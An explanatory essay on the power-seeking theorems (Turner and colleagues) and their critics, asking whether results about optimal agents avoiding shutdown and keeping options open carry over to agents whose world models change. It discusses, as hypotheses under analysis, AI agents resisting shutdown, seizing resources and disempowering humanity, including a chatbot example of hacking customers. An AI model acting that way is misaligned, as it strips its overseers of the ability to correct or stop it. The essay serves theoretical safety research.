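# Power-seeking theorems and agents whose world models change

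## The power-seeking theorems and the states they are proved over

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about how an agent tends to behave when its goal is unknown. They make precise an older, informal idea from AI research called *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with quite different goals will all tend to stay in operation, gather resources and keep their options open, because doing so helps with so many goals. Steve Omohundro put forward a version in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a standard statement in 2012. For a given environment, the theorems compare how many of the agent's possible goals make it best to keep options open with how many make it best to close them.

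*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known count; a version appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021. Most later theorems build on its model, as Thorstad points out while criticizing that model in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

The count runs over a fixed set of states of the world. This isn't a problem for an arcade game, but it may be a problem for an agent that makes discoveries, because such an agent plans with a world model that keeps adding new states and revising old ones. Whether a theorem about the fixed set constrains what that agent does depends on the theorems' exact claims, which are covered first.

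### Pac-Man as a Markov decision process

In Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts, which kill him on contact. A *state* is a complete description of the game at one moment, including where Pac-Man and the ghosts are and which pellets remain. An *action* is a push of the joystick. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. If knowing the earlier history would not change these probabilities, the states, actions and transition probabilities form a *Markov decision process*, or MDP.

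A *reward function* assigns a number to every state. It need not resemble the game's score. For example, it can give 1 to the screen on which a ghost has caught Pac-Man and 0 to every other state. The theorems hold the game's dynamics fixed and let the reward function vary.

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value from a given starting state is the expected sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the *discount rate*. At γ = 0.5, a reward three steps away counts for an eighth as much as an immediate one, while near γ = 1 distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. An *optimal policy* achieves the highest possible value from every state.

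Two kinds of state matter later. In a *terminal* state, every action leads straight back to the same state. A "game over" screen is an example, and MDPs often represent an agent's shutdown this way. In a *1-cycle*, at least one action leads straight back to the same state, so the agent can stay there but may also be able to leave.

Turner and colleagues record what a policy does as a *visit distribution*, a list that gives, for each state, the discounted number of times the agent will be in it. The policy's value is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward of its state. In the theorems, an agent's "options" at a state are the set of visit distributions available from there.

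### What "most reward functions" means

The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by shuffling which states receive which rewards, including the original. Turner and colleagues' definition of "most" (their Definition 6.5) compares two quantities that depend on the reward function, such as the value of going right and the value of going left. The first is at least as large as the second "for most" reward functions if every orbit has at least as many members that make the first strictly larger as members that make the second strictly larger. The definition covers probability distributions over reward functions, and a single known reward function is the special case in which one function has all the probability.

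This is weaker than ordinary usage because an even split satisfies it and ties count for neither side. But it is also strong, because it must hold in every orbit, so no family of goals closed under shuffling can have the opposite tendency.

A stripped-down Pac-Man shows why such claims are true. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, suppose that the game has three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with an apple or with a cherry. Hand out the rewards 10, 5 and 0 in every possible way:

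| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | cherry |

Two of the six favor death and four favor survival.

Every orbit has at least as many reward functions that favor survival as favor death. Swapping the rewards of the ghost and the apple turns any function that gives the ghost the strictly highest reward into one that gives it to the apple. Swapping again restores the original, so two different functions never turn into the same one. The argument doesn't work in reverse, because a function that gives the cherry the highest reward still does so after this swap. Swapping the ghost and the cherry instead produces a second set of survival-favoring functions, which explains the two-to-one ratio. The result also holds when rewards are tied. For example,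 the rewards 10, 10 and 0 have an orbit of only three members, of which one strictly favors survival, none strictly favors death and two are indifferent.

The 2021 theorems guarantee only that at least as many permutations of a reward function favor power-seeking as favor the alternative. Turner and Tadepalli later proved a version with "at least n times as many", and extended the argument to agents that do not optimize.

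### Keeping options open

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, POWER (Definition 5.2), starts from the optimal value of a state, averaged over a distribution D of reward functions, and makes two corrections. It subtracts the reward of the current state, over which the agent has no control, and it rescales so that the number stays finite as γ approaches 1:

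POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over D of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the value of an optimal policy from state s under the reward function R.

Their running example is a small map with three exits. One leads to a terminal state, shutdown. The other two lead to a left-hand room and a right-hand room, each with two inner states that the agent can move between. The agent can stay in either inner state on the right, but in only one on the left. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The POWER of shutdown is then 1/2, the average of one draw. The POWER of an inner state on the right is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. For the inner state on the left where the agent can stay, POWER falls from 2/3 at γ = 0 to 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because an agent that prefers the other inner state can be there only every second step.

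These figures depend on D. If D assigns all probability to the reward function that gives reward only for shutdown, then shutdown has the greatest POWER of any state on the map. So the general results about POWER are also "for most" results.

Proposition 6.9 is the main result for agents with any discount rate. Suppose an agent in state s can take action a or a′, and the options after a *contain a copy* of the options after a′. This means that some relabeling that swaps states in pairs turns every visit distribution available after a′ into one available after a. Two results then hold for every discount rate γ from 0 to 1.

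- If the agent cannot get back to s after taking a′, then for most distributions of reward functions a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′.
- If the only way from s to the states beyond a and a′ is through those two actions (or actions with identical effects), then for most distributions a is at least as likely as a′ to be optimal.

If a also offers an option outside the copy, and that option is uniquely optimal for some reward function and discount rate, the reverse claims fail for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. On the small map, the right-hand room contains a copy of the left-hand room plus something extra, so going right is favored.

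The proof is the ghost-and-apple exchange on a larger scale. If some reward function makes left strictly better than right, swapping the rewards according to the relabeling makes right strictly better. Each left-hand option has a copy on the right, which now earns what the original used to earn, so right is worth at least what left was worth before. Each left-hand option now earns what its copy used to earn, which was less than the best on the left, so left is worth less than it was before. The condition about other routes ensures that the swap doesn't change the value of any third action.

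In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner gave an everyday example. Before going shopping, you can ask a friend for a lift or tell the friend to get out of your life. Asking for a lift leaves open everything you could do after the insult, and more. He also called the condition "a pretty delicate graphical requirement", because one part of the environment has to fit exactly inside another.

### Average reward and shutdown

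The second group of results is easier to apply but assumes a very patient agent, one that maximizes its average reward per step over an unlimited future. Nothing that happens on the way to its final situation counts. Only the long-run share of time it spends in each state matters, and Turner and colleagues call these shares a *recurrent state distribution*. The simplest kind comes from staying in one 1-cycle forever.

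Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run patterns, D and D′, both available from the same starting state. Suppose D contains a copy of D′, and the patterns in D and D′ share no states with any other pattern that could be strictly best. Then for most distributions of reward functions, D is at least as likely as D′ to contain an optimal pattern. Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single 1-cycle. If the agent can reach at least one other 1-cycle, then for most distributions, ending up somewhere else is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in the given one. If it can reach two or more others, the reverse claim is false.

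The corollary is about where the agent stays. A robot may pause in the middle of a room, which is a 1-cycle, and then move on. But an agent can't leave a terminal state, so one that tends not to end up in shutdown must also tend not to enter it. This is exactly what the claim that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown means. Turner and colleagues treat Pac-Man the same way when there is a ghost to his left. Going left leads to one final screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of long-run patterns.

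The Pac-Man result depends on how the game's endings are divided into states, not only on the maze and the ghosts. Turner and colleagues assume that the "game over" screen shows the final configuration of the board, so different deaths end in different states. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked what happens if every game ends on the same blank screen. Turner answered that average-optimal policies then have no particular tendency to stay alive.

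Optimal behavior also does not always lead to the state with the greatest POWER. In one of Turner and colleagues' counterexamples, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. On AXRP, Turner gives the example of a person who can teleport anywhere on earth except one spot. An upgrade that adds the missing spot would increase the person's power, but getting it takes an extra step, and for most destinations going directly is better.

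### What the proofs assume

- The sets of states and actions are finite, and neither they nor the transition probabilities change while the agent acts.
- The agent observes the whole state at every step.
- The agent's policy is optimal. Filan raised the old example of a machine that wants as many digits of pi as possible and therefore wants more computers. An optimal policy simply writes down the correct digits, so the usual reason for acquiring computers never enters the model.
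- Rewards attach to states, and any state may receive any reward.
- The environment has the required symmetry exactly. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness can spoil it, and they hope for results about "almost similar" cases.

They acknowledge most of this. They note that real tasks are usually only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, and they write that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. They also conjecture that far-sighted agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues more generally that results resting on substantial assumptions about goals or the environment can give only limited support to instrumental convergence.

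The power-seeking theorems depend on being able to permute rewards freely among states. If a designer builds rewards from a few features of the state, permuting them may produce a reward function that those features can't express, and Turner told Filan that the symmetry arguments may then fail. If rewards attach to whole histories of actions and observations instead of to states, the tendency to seek power disappears in deterministic environments, where exactly as many goals favor left as favor right.

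The count also treats every member of an orbit alike. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to write good reward functions rather than choosing them at random. Thorstad takes this objection further by imagining an agent on the three-exit map that values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2. This agent will shut itself down. Some rearrangements of those numbers would have sent it into one of the rooms, but the agent maximizes the values it actually has. Thorstad is right about any agent whose goal is known. The theorems are useful to someone who does not know the goal, but that person still needs a reason to think the rearranged goals are roughly as likely as the original.

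In another objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, each one step from every other, which the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Proposition 6.9 implies that most reward functions favor entering it. If we accept that conclusion, the danger of power-seeking has an easy remedy. A natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them alike. But then the number of states no longer predicts the agent's choice, either in Dreamland's case or in that of ordinary shutdown. The reply depends on how the agent groups states, which the theorem's conditions don't describe.

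### A fixed set of states for an inventive world

One could reject the theorems much earlier, on the ground that a world that keeps producing new things has no fixed set of states. The biologist Stuart Kauffman has defended this premise for decades. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, contrast physics, where one can write down the space of possible configurations in advance, with biological evolution, where that space keeps changing in ways no one can state beforehand. Kauffman's favorite example is the swim bladder, which evolved from the lungs of lungfish. Once it existed, a bacterium could adapt to live in it, and he holds that this way of life was not even possible before. In *Emergence Is Not Engineering*, a recent interview in Noema, he says that the biosphere creates new possibilities that nobody can deduce.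 He makes the same argument about the economy, where the new things are inventions.

A simple reply is to define the set of states as all physically possible states, including those nobody has reached or imagined. A fish with a swim bladder and a fish with a bacterium in its swim bladder are both arrangements of particles that were physically possible before there were any fish. When evolution or an inventor produces something new, the state reached was already in the set, so the set doesn't change.

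Kauffman concedes much of what the fixed-set reply requires. According to Van der Merwe's *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, Kauffman thinks the structure of a heart at a given time could in principle be explained in terms of its particles, but denies that physics could explain why hearts came to exist and why their function is to pump blood. Kauffman also argues that the universe has made only a tiny fraction of all possible complex things, and it is hard to say what that is a fraction of unless the unmade things already belong to some set. One of Van der Merwe's objections is that Kauffman never explains what fixes the range of possibilities. Van der Merwe considers natural law, our intuitions, and nothing at all, and finds that none fits the rest of the theory. On the fixed-set reply, natural law fixes the range.

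The reply depends on a bounded region and some rounding, because positions vary continuously and the set of states must be finite. Nobody could list the resulting states or compute an optimal policy over them, but the theorems don't require either. Their conclusions hold if the set exists and has the right symmetries. The reply therefore answers the objection that there is no fixed set of states.

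Only the part of Kauffman's point about description still holds. Before swim bladders existed, no one had a concept for them, and an agent can plan only with the concepts it has.

### The agent's model and how it changes

The *true state space* is the fixed set of all physically possible states, including those no one has yet reached or conceived. The *agent's model* is the set of states, actions and transition probabilities over which the agent plans at a given time. The *model map* is the function that sends each true state to the model state under which the agent classifies it. If the map sends two true states to the same model state, the agent's plans cannot treat them differently. The map also assigns a model state to each true state the agent has never imagined, perhaps a catch-all such as "something else", or perhaps a category where the state does not belong.

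*The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) contains a precedent for this. It describes one world using two collections of events, those an outside observer can distinguish and the subset that the agent can distinguish. The model map draws the same distinction using states instead of events, and here the map may change over time.

A *discovery* is an event that adds states or actions to the agent's model, or changes how the model divides the old ones. When a tenant learns that the kitchen window opens onto a fire escape, the building stays the same, but the tenant's model gains an action (climbing out) and a state (standing on the fire escape).

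A *refinement* is a change that only splits existing model states into finer ones. For example, someone who treats all white mushrooms as one category might learn that some are deadly and split the category in two. Each new state lies entirely within an old one, so ignoring the new distinction recovers the old model.

A *reorganization* is a change in which new model states cut across the old ones. Suppose a cook sorts dishes into breakfasts and dinners, but after being diagnosed with coeliac disease sorts them only by whether they contain gluten. Each new group contains some breakfasts and some dinners, so neither old group can be recovered from the new ones. If the cook kept both distinctions and ended up with four groups, the change would be a refinement.

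A theorem about the true state space *transfers* to an agent when it yields a correct prediction about what the agent does while planning over its own model. Turner has said on AXRP that his research agenda must at some point confront agents' ontologies and learned world models, and that an agent which cannot conceive of power-seeking plans will not carry them out. (Whether the designers' choice of encoding already settles which states count, as he argues in *MDPs are not subjective*, is a separate dispute.)

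An appendix to Turner and colleagues' paper contains a case where transfer fails. An agent first goes left or right. On the left, half of its actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, it has 10^(10^10) actions. One leads to a first final state, one to a second, and all the others to a third. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the first two. If rewards over the five true final states are independent and identically distributed, with no ties, the best state is on the right with probability 3/5. But the agent's model has two final states on the left and only one on the right, so even if it plans optimally over that model, it goes left with probability 2/3 until someone shows it the two missing actions.

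## From a theorem about the true states to a prediction about behavior

The agent with two untried actions tends to go left, although most reward functions favor going right. The theorems are not wrong about this environment. The mistake is in the argument that leads from them to the agent's behavior, which people usually leave partly unstated. Written out, it goes like this:

1. *Symmetry.* The true state space has the symmetry that a power-seeking theorem requires. For example, the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another.
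2. *Optimality.* The agent acts as an optimal policy over the true states would.
3. *Closure.* The agent's possible goals are closed under permuting the true states. If it could have ended up with some reward function, it could about as easily have ended up with any rearrangement of it.
4. *Conclusion.* The agent tends to keep its options open.

The theorem uses only symmetry, and its result is a count of reward functions. If agents are optimal, this is also a count of behaviors, because each agent does what is best according to its reward function. Closure makes the count relevant to a real agent, whose goal comes from a particular source.

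### What a learned model does to each premise

Symmetry is a property of the true states, the actions and the transition probabilities, not of the agent's model. An option the agent has never noticed is still part of the environment, so the agent's discoveries don't change whether this premise holds.

It is less safe to assume that the agent acts optimally. An agent that plans over a model picks the action with the highest value in that model. In its account of instrumental behavior, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the value of a policy as the expected utility of the trajectories it generates in a specified environment model, so an action that looks useful in an inaccurate model may fail or make things worse. The model may lack an action, as the tenant's does, or have the wrong probabilities. It may also combine two true states that call for different actions into one model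 state, and then even perfect planning doesn't help.

Closure can fail even when the model contains no errors. Suppose an agent can go left to shutdown or right to a garden, and the garden has three possible true endings that the agent's model treats as one. If the agent's goals attach to model states, all three garden endings get the same reward. Take the goal that gives 10 to shutdown and 0 to the garden. Over the true states, this goal's orbit has four members, one for each ending that could receive the 10, and three of them favor going right. But the agent can't have any of those three goals, because each rewards one garden ending above the other two. It can have the goal that gives 10 to the whole garden and 0 to shutdown, but that goal belongs to a different orbit of the true states. Over the model's two endings, the orbit has only two members, one favoring left and the other favoring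 right.

The garden agent does what an optimal policy over the true states would do for its goal, so optimality holds, but closure fails. For the agent with the untried actions, closure holds because its goals range freely over all five true final states, but optimality fails because it doesn't know how to reach two of them. A defense of the argument therefore needs to support both premises, since an accurate model doesn't guarantee a rich set of goals, or vice versa.

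Both premises were disputed before anyone raised the issue of learned models. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems treat human override as a cost, points out that Turner himself has argued that reward is not what trained policies optimize, and takes this as a general caution against inferring what trained policies do from what optimal ones do. It also cites work by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár that replaces the full set of goals with those compatible with the agent's training, and argues that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. So a prediction can rest on an assumption about goals other than closure under every permutation, but that assumption has to specify which goals training allows.

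### Three claims about one window

Suppose the tenant's landlord offers to brick up the kitchen window to keep out drafts. The tenant doesn't know that the window opens onto a fire escape. Someone might use a power-seeking theorem to make three different claims about this case, and people often conflate them.

One claim is that the true state space limits what the tenant can bring about. Once that window is bricked up, nobody can leave by it, whatever they believe. In general, no policy earns more than the optimal value, so an agent with a faulty model can do no better than a perfect planner in the same position. POWER is therefore an upper limit on what such an agent can achieve on average across the goals in the distribution. No discovery can undermine this claim, but it concerns capability and doesn't predict whether the tenant will accept the offer.

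Another claim is that a theorem re-proved on the tenant's current model predicts the tenant's choice. In that model, the window currently leads nowhere, so accepting and refusing open equivalent options, and no orbit favors either. After the tenant learns about the fire escape, refusing keeps an exit that accepting would destroy, so the theorem favors refusing. Each prediction is sound if the model has the required symmetry, the tenant plans well over it, and the tenant's goals are closed under permuting the model's states. Neither prediction needs a premise about the true states, so we can't infer from either how the choice will turn out.

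For the theorem to transfer, the remaining claim must hold, which is that the theorem applied to the true building predicts the tenant's choice. The prediction is that tenants tend to refuse the offer, and it is wrong about tenants who have not looked out of the window.

I suspect that the last claim sounds plausible mostly because it borrows from the other two.

The true building determines what is at stake for the tenant, and tenants who know the building tend to refuse. To apply this to the tenant in the kitchen, we must also assume that the tenant's model matches the building in the respects that matter.

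### The 2021 dispute over which states count

Turner and his critics argued in 2021 about the closely related question of who or what decides which states the MDP contains. The argument began with an objection from a commenter who goes by Ofer. If a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the state includes the blog's contents, then two different sequences of actions never lead to the same state. The state graph becomes a regular tree, in which every state has the same number of branches until the end, and every state has equal POWER when rewards are independent and identically distributed. POWER would then depend on an arbitrary decision to include the blog in the state.

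Turner, who writes that he used to accept the objection, replied in a post called *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* (titled *MDPs are not subjective* on his own site). He argues that a trained policy takes in an encoded state, such as a camera image or a game screen, and outputs an encoded action, such as a number sent to a motor. If what the agent sees next depends only on what it sees now and what it does, these two encodings and the real dynamics determine the MDP. Saying that Pac-Man's death by the red ghost is "5 googolplex" different final states (a googolplex is 10^(10^100)) is therefore a claim about the encoding, and Turner calls that claim "both falsifiable and false". If it were true, he adds, optimal policies would tend to die at once, because death would lead to so many final states.

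Ofer's next example was a sales chatbot whose state is all the text that it and the customer have written, possibly including messages it sends after the customer has closed the window. POWER is again the same in every state. Turner agreed, but saw no problem because he thought no instrumental goals were convergent in that setting. Ofer objected that a capable enough chatbot might hack the customer, seize resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner thought this switched from an MDP about text to an MDP about the world. Ofer explained that he meant a state that records the position of every atom, with the chatbot's messages appearing in the world as if by magic. Turner answered that if nothing in the world can stop the messages or add to them, the agent can't gain or lose power, however complicated the world is.

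Ofer and Turner were partly talking about different things. Ofer had a particular goal in mind, the total the customer pays, and an agent with that goal might well do what he describes. Turner was asking whether most goals would lead to that behavior.

Ofer's best example is the *action logger*, which only adds a list of the agent's past actions to the state. He found it absurd that such a trivial addition could abolish instrumental convergence. The stripped-down Pac-Man, with its ghost, apple and cherry, shows how this happens when the logger records two moves. Going right and then choosing gives one apple ending and one cherry ending. Going left kills Pac-Man, but the logger still records a second push of the joystick, so there are two ghost endings with different logs. With two endings on each side, equal numbers of rearrangements of the rewards favor death and survival.

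Turner accepted this result but disputed what it meant. Goals from the original game ignore the log, so they give both ghost endings the same reward and still favor survival two to one. The ratio becomes even only when goals that depend on the log's contents are included. He also objected that the logger works "supernaturally", since it goes on recording the choices of an agent that has been blown up, and a security camera in the room would not do that. The two men disagreed about the argument's closure premise. The log-ignoring goals are closed under permuting the game's original endings but not under permuting the logged ones.

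In his last comment, Ofer argued that the device is unnecessary if the agent's past actions can be worked out from the present state. He said this is possible in any deterministic environment with reversible dynamics, except where several actions have the same effect. Of his points, this one matters most for a fixed set of physical states. Turner had already written that he didn't want to put more time into the exchange, and the thread contains no reply from him to this comment.

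A switched-off agent's actions have no effects, so its branch of the tree stops dividing. If an agent has k actions at each step and each leaves some physical trace, a running agent can reach k^n different endings in n steps, while a switched-off agent can reach only one. The theorems therefore still favor staying on. But over very fine physical states they no longer favor gathering resources, because a rich agent and a poor agent both have k^n endings, each set contains a copy of the other, and every orbit splits evenly between them. Rounding the states, which a finite set requires, erases some of the traces and may bring back the difference between rich and poor agents, but the result then depends on the rounding. The reply to Kauffman established that a fixed set of states exists, but not that the set has symmetries that favor power in the everyday sense.

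Adam Shimi, another commenter, agreed with Turner's conclusion but not his reasons. He granted that the world fixes the rest once someone has chosen the interface between agent and world, but argued that the choice of interface is open. For example, one could encode Pac-Man with three states, "red ghost", "start" and "live happily ever after", and going right would no longer seek power. Shimi thought that practical pressures narrow the choice, because an encoding needs more states than his three to perform well and fewer than Ofer's to be simple. He expected the encodings in between to be similar enough that the power-seeking results would probably not change.

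Turner responded that there need not be one right encoding. To predict what agents will do, he would take the underlying environment, consider the encodings designers might supply, fix a distribution of goals for each, and apply the theorems. He called it plausible that the choice of encoding makes little difference in practice, but said he was not yet claiming it.

### A new application after each discovery

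Turner is right that, given an agent and its encoding, which states there are is a matter of fact. But his answer means the theorems are about the encoded states, which may not be the true ones. It also assumes that someone supplies the encoding and then never changes it. Turner noted in the comments that by "model" he did not mean the agent's own world model, and that he regretted using the word.

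Raw sensor readings rarely work as the states of an MDP, although using them would keep the encoding fixed when the agent makes a discovery. A camera image of a closed door doesn't show whether the agent locked it a minute ago, so what happens next depends on more than the current image. Turner thinks his point about encodings also holds for partly observed environments, but the theorems don't cover such environments. An agent in one has to build its own summary of the situation, using whatever concepts it has, and plan over that summary. If we apply the theorems with those summaries as the states, a discovery changes the states.

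Turner's remarks to Ofer about the chatbot fit this reading. He wrote that if one updates the encodings and dynamics to include ways of gaining resources in the real world, POWER and the probability that each action is optimal will change. For an inventive agent, this means we have to check the theorem's conditions again after every discovery. A result proved before the tenant looked out of the window doesn't carry over to the tenant afterward. Shimi's tradeoff between simplicity and performance may also change, because a learning agent, unlike a designer who settles the tradeoff once, may settle it differently each time it finds a distinction worth drawing.

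### Having a use for power and pursuing it

Thorstad finds a gap in the argument that would remain even if the agent's model were perfect. He splits Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence into two claims. The first, *Goal Realization*, is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, *Goal Pursuit*, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom treats Goal Pursuit as a consequence of Goal Realization, but Thorstad denies that it follows. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

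The bank example doesn't depend on the agent's model, since Thorstad knows what a bank is. It is also a weaker objection to the theorems than to Bostrom's informal statement. A reward function in an MDP covers everything the agent cares about, including its scruples, so an optimal policy already accounts for them. The example then raises a question about closure, namely how likely a real agent is to have a reward function with strong scruples.

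Learned models create a separate gap between the two claims. Goal Realization is about what would help an agent, which depends on the true states, while Goal Pursuit is about what the agent does, which depends on its model. The fire escape would help the tenant survive a fire, but the tenant makes no effort to keep it. An agent with one goal and no scruples could also make no effort to keep something that would help it.

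Thorstad thinks that the argument for existential risk from AI needs a still stronger claim, which he calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: agents will pursue such things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He objects that Turner and colleagues argue for a different claim, that agents will resist being shut down. He adds that their kind of power is compatible with almost any aim, since an agent gains POWER by being better placed to benefit humanity or save the whales. Neither objection depends on how the agent represents the world.

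The same is mostly true of his argument that rearranged goals need not be realistic possibilities. He puts the value of helping an old lady across the street at 1 and the value of robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of outcomes, many more rearrangements of his values favor a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. This is a good objection to closure, and it is directly relevant to discovery. When someone learns of ten new ways to harm a neighbor, their model gains ten new states and the count over orbits shifts toward harm, even though their wish to harm the neighbor may not have changed.

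Two of Thorstad's other points do depend on the agent's model. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow for the idea that disempowering humans might close options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. An agent will count that as a loss only if its model distinguishes the things people might have done. An earlier version of the paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), describes a "wise fool problem". Theorists suppose that an agent has flexible internal representations and plans well enough to overpower humanity, but then describe it with the tools of simple reinforcement learning, which leave out its ability to represent reasons against overpowering humanity. If the agent's representations are that rich, a theorem about its choices should be about them.

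### When convergence results predict a choice

Tarsney takes a more favorable view of instrumental convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he asks how far we can use it to predict the choices of an agent whose goals we don't know. He uses finite decision trees instead of an MDP, with outcomes drawn from a fixed, finite set. Each strategy gives a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to every outcome, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries. The agent maximizes expected utility. Its utilities come from a distribution that makes all rearrangements of utilities among the outcomes equally likely, rules out no pattern of utilities, and gives zero probability to complete indifference.

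The prediction we can make depends on what it means for one set to be larger than another. Suppose an agent chooses between two branches of the tree.

| How the larger set relates to the smaller one | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Contains all of it and more | More likely than not to choose the larger |
| Contains it with room to spare in every direction | Almost certain to choose the larger |
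| Contains a relabeled copy of it and more | At least as likely to choose the larger |
| Contains a relabeled copy with room to spare in every direction | More likely than not to choose the larger |

Many pairs of branches stand in none of these relations, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of branches could predict choices in this way. His example has ten possible outcomes. The first branch lets the agent eliminate any one outcome and draw evenly from the other nine. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, with the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 on the first branch and 11/12 on the second. An agent that cares about a single outcome gets 1/9 on the first and 1/4 on the second. So the prediction depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please, which we can't tell without knowing its goals.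 Both agents understand their options completely, so this limit doesn't come from faulty models.

Tarsney expects convergence to be more useful for predicting behavior when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help with almost any goal, so most agents would want it unless their prospects were already very good or the drawbacks of trying were too great. If future AI agents live among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they value, he thinks convergence may be of rather little use for predicting what they do.

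His results differ in how much they depend on the agent's concepts. The two that use relabeled copies need closure, as Turner and colleagues' theorems do. The two that use plain containment depend less on those concepts. If every lottery on one branch is also available on the other, this remains true after an agent groups some of the outcomes together, although the extra lotteries may no longer look any different to it. Near-absolute power also holds under any grouping, since an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about any group of outcomes.

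All of this still assumes that the agent knows what each branch offers. Tarsney's agents do, because the decision tree they plan over is the one they face. But a tenant who mistakes the building's master key for an old bicycle key may well throw it away, even though it opens every flat. Tarsney also assumes that agents are certain their utilities will never change, which is harder to accept if a discovery can change the categories in which an agent's goals are framed.

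## Which symmetries survive in a coarse or reorganized model

When a discovery regroups the true states, it also changes how the agent's possible goals can be rearranged. Turner gives a general test for whether a power-seeking tendency survives such a change. He devised it for the related problem of designers building reward functions from a few features of the state.

### Relabeling states and relabeling features

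A *feature* is a number that describes a state, such as how many keys a character is carrying. A featurized reward function multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results, so a goal is a list of coefficients. Most ways of shuffling rewards among states can't be expressed in this form, but one can still shuffle the coefficients among the features.

In Turner's example, an agent starts in the middle of a small grid. It can end up in two places if it goes left and in three if it goes right. Turner and Tadepalli count how many whole copies of the smaller set fit into the larger one. If n copies fit, at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit makes the larger set at least as good. Only one whole copy of two places fits into three, so the guaranteed share for going right is 1/2. (If all five rewards differ, the actual share is 3/5, because the best place is on the right in three cases out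 of five.)

Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape the agent is standing on. The left has a triangle and a blank square, and the right has a circle, a star and a blank square. A goal has three coefficients, one per shape, and a blank square earns nothing. If a goal makes left strictly better, swapping the triangle's coefficient with either the circle's or the star's makes right strictly better. The guaranteed share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 because the blank squares, one on each side, no longer affect the comparison, leaving one shape on the left and two on the right.

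Turner's condition explains why the argument still works. Let φ be a relabeling of the states that copies the left-hand places into the right-hand ones, and let ψ be a relabeling of the features. The tendency carries over if

feat(φ(s)) = ψ(feat(s))

for every state s, where feat(s) is the list of features of s. In words, relabeling the state and then reading off its features gives the same result as reading off the features and then relabeling them. In the grid, φ swaps the triangle's square with the circle's, and one blank square with the other. If we start from the triangle's square, relabeling takes us to the circle's square, whose feature is "circle". If we read off "triangle" first and then swap the names of the two shapes, we also get "circle".

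When the condition holds, the feature lists available on the right include a relabeled copy of those available on the left. Swapping ghost and apple then works with coefficients in place of rewards. The relabeled goals must also be ones the agent could have, an explicit condition of Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem.

The condition can fail in an environment that looks symmetric. Suppose the features are the agent's coordinates x and y, so the reward is ax + by. Going left leads to (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) or (1, 1). Multiplying both features by −1 exchanges the two sides, but swapping x with y does not. An agent with a = b = −1 gets 1 or 2 on the left and −1 or −2 on the right, so it goes left. Swapping a and b leaves its reward function unchanged, so its orbit contains only that function, which favors left.

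The agent with two negative coefficients still goes left even if we add a hundred places on the right, all with positive coordinates. With those additions, 51 copies of the left-hand set fit into the right-hand one, so the theorem over raw states strongly favors going right.

Features can also weaken a tendency without removing it. Turner and Tadepalli analyze Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. Far more final screens require leaving the first room than staying in it, so if any screen can have any reward, the guaranteed ratio in favor of leaving is very large. They then let the reward depend only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end. The first room contains only a key, while a player who leaves can finish with just a sword, just a torch or just an amulet. If items have positive value, the guaranteed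 ratio is three to one. Turner notes that features recording only whether the agent is alive or dead would reduce the ratio to one to one, even if it was a thousand to one over the raw states.

A learned model is a featurization of this kind. It has one feature per model state, equal to 1 for the true states grouped into that model state and 0 for all others. Turner's condition therefore applies to any model an agent might have.

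### Exact abstraction

Computer science has an older theory of which distinctions an agent can safely ignore. Two states are *bisimilar* if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same chance, from either state, of leading to each group of bisimilar states. In an example from *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019), the relevant facts about a room are where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and an agent can ignore the wallpaper.

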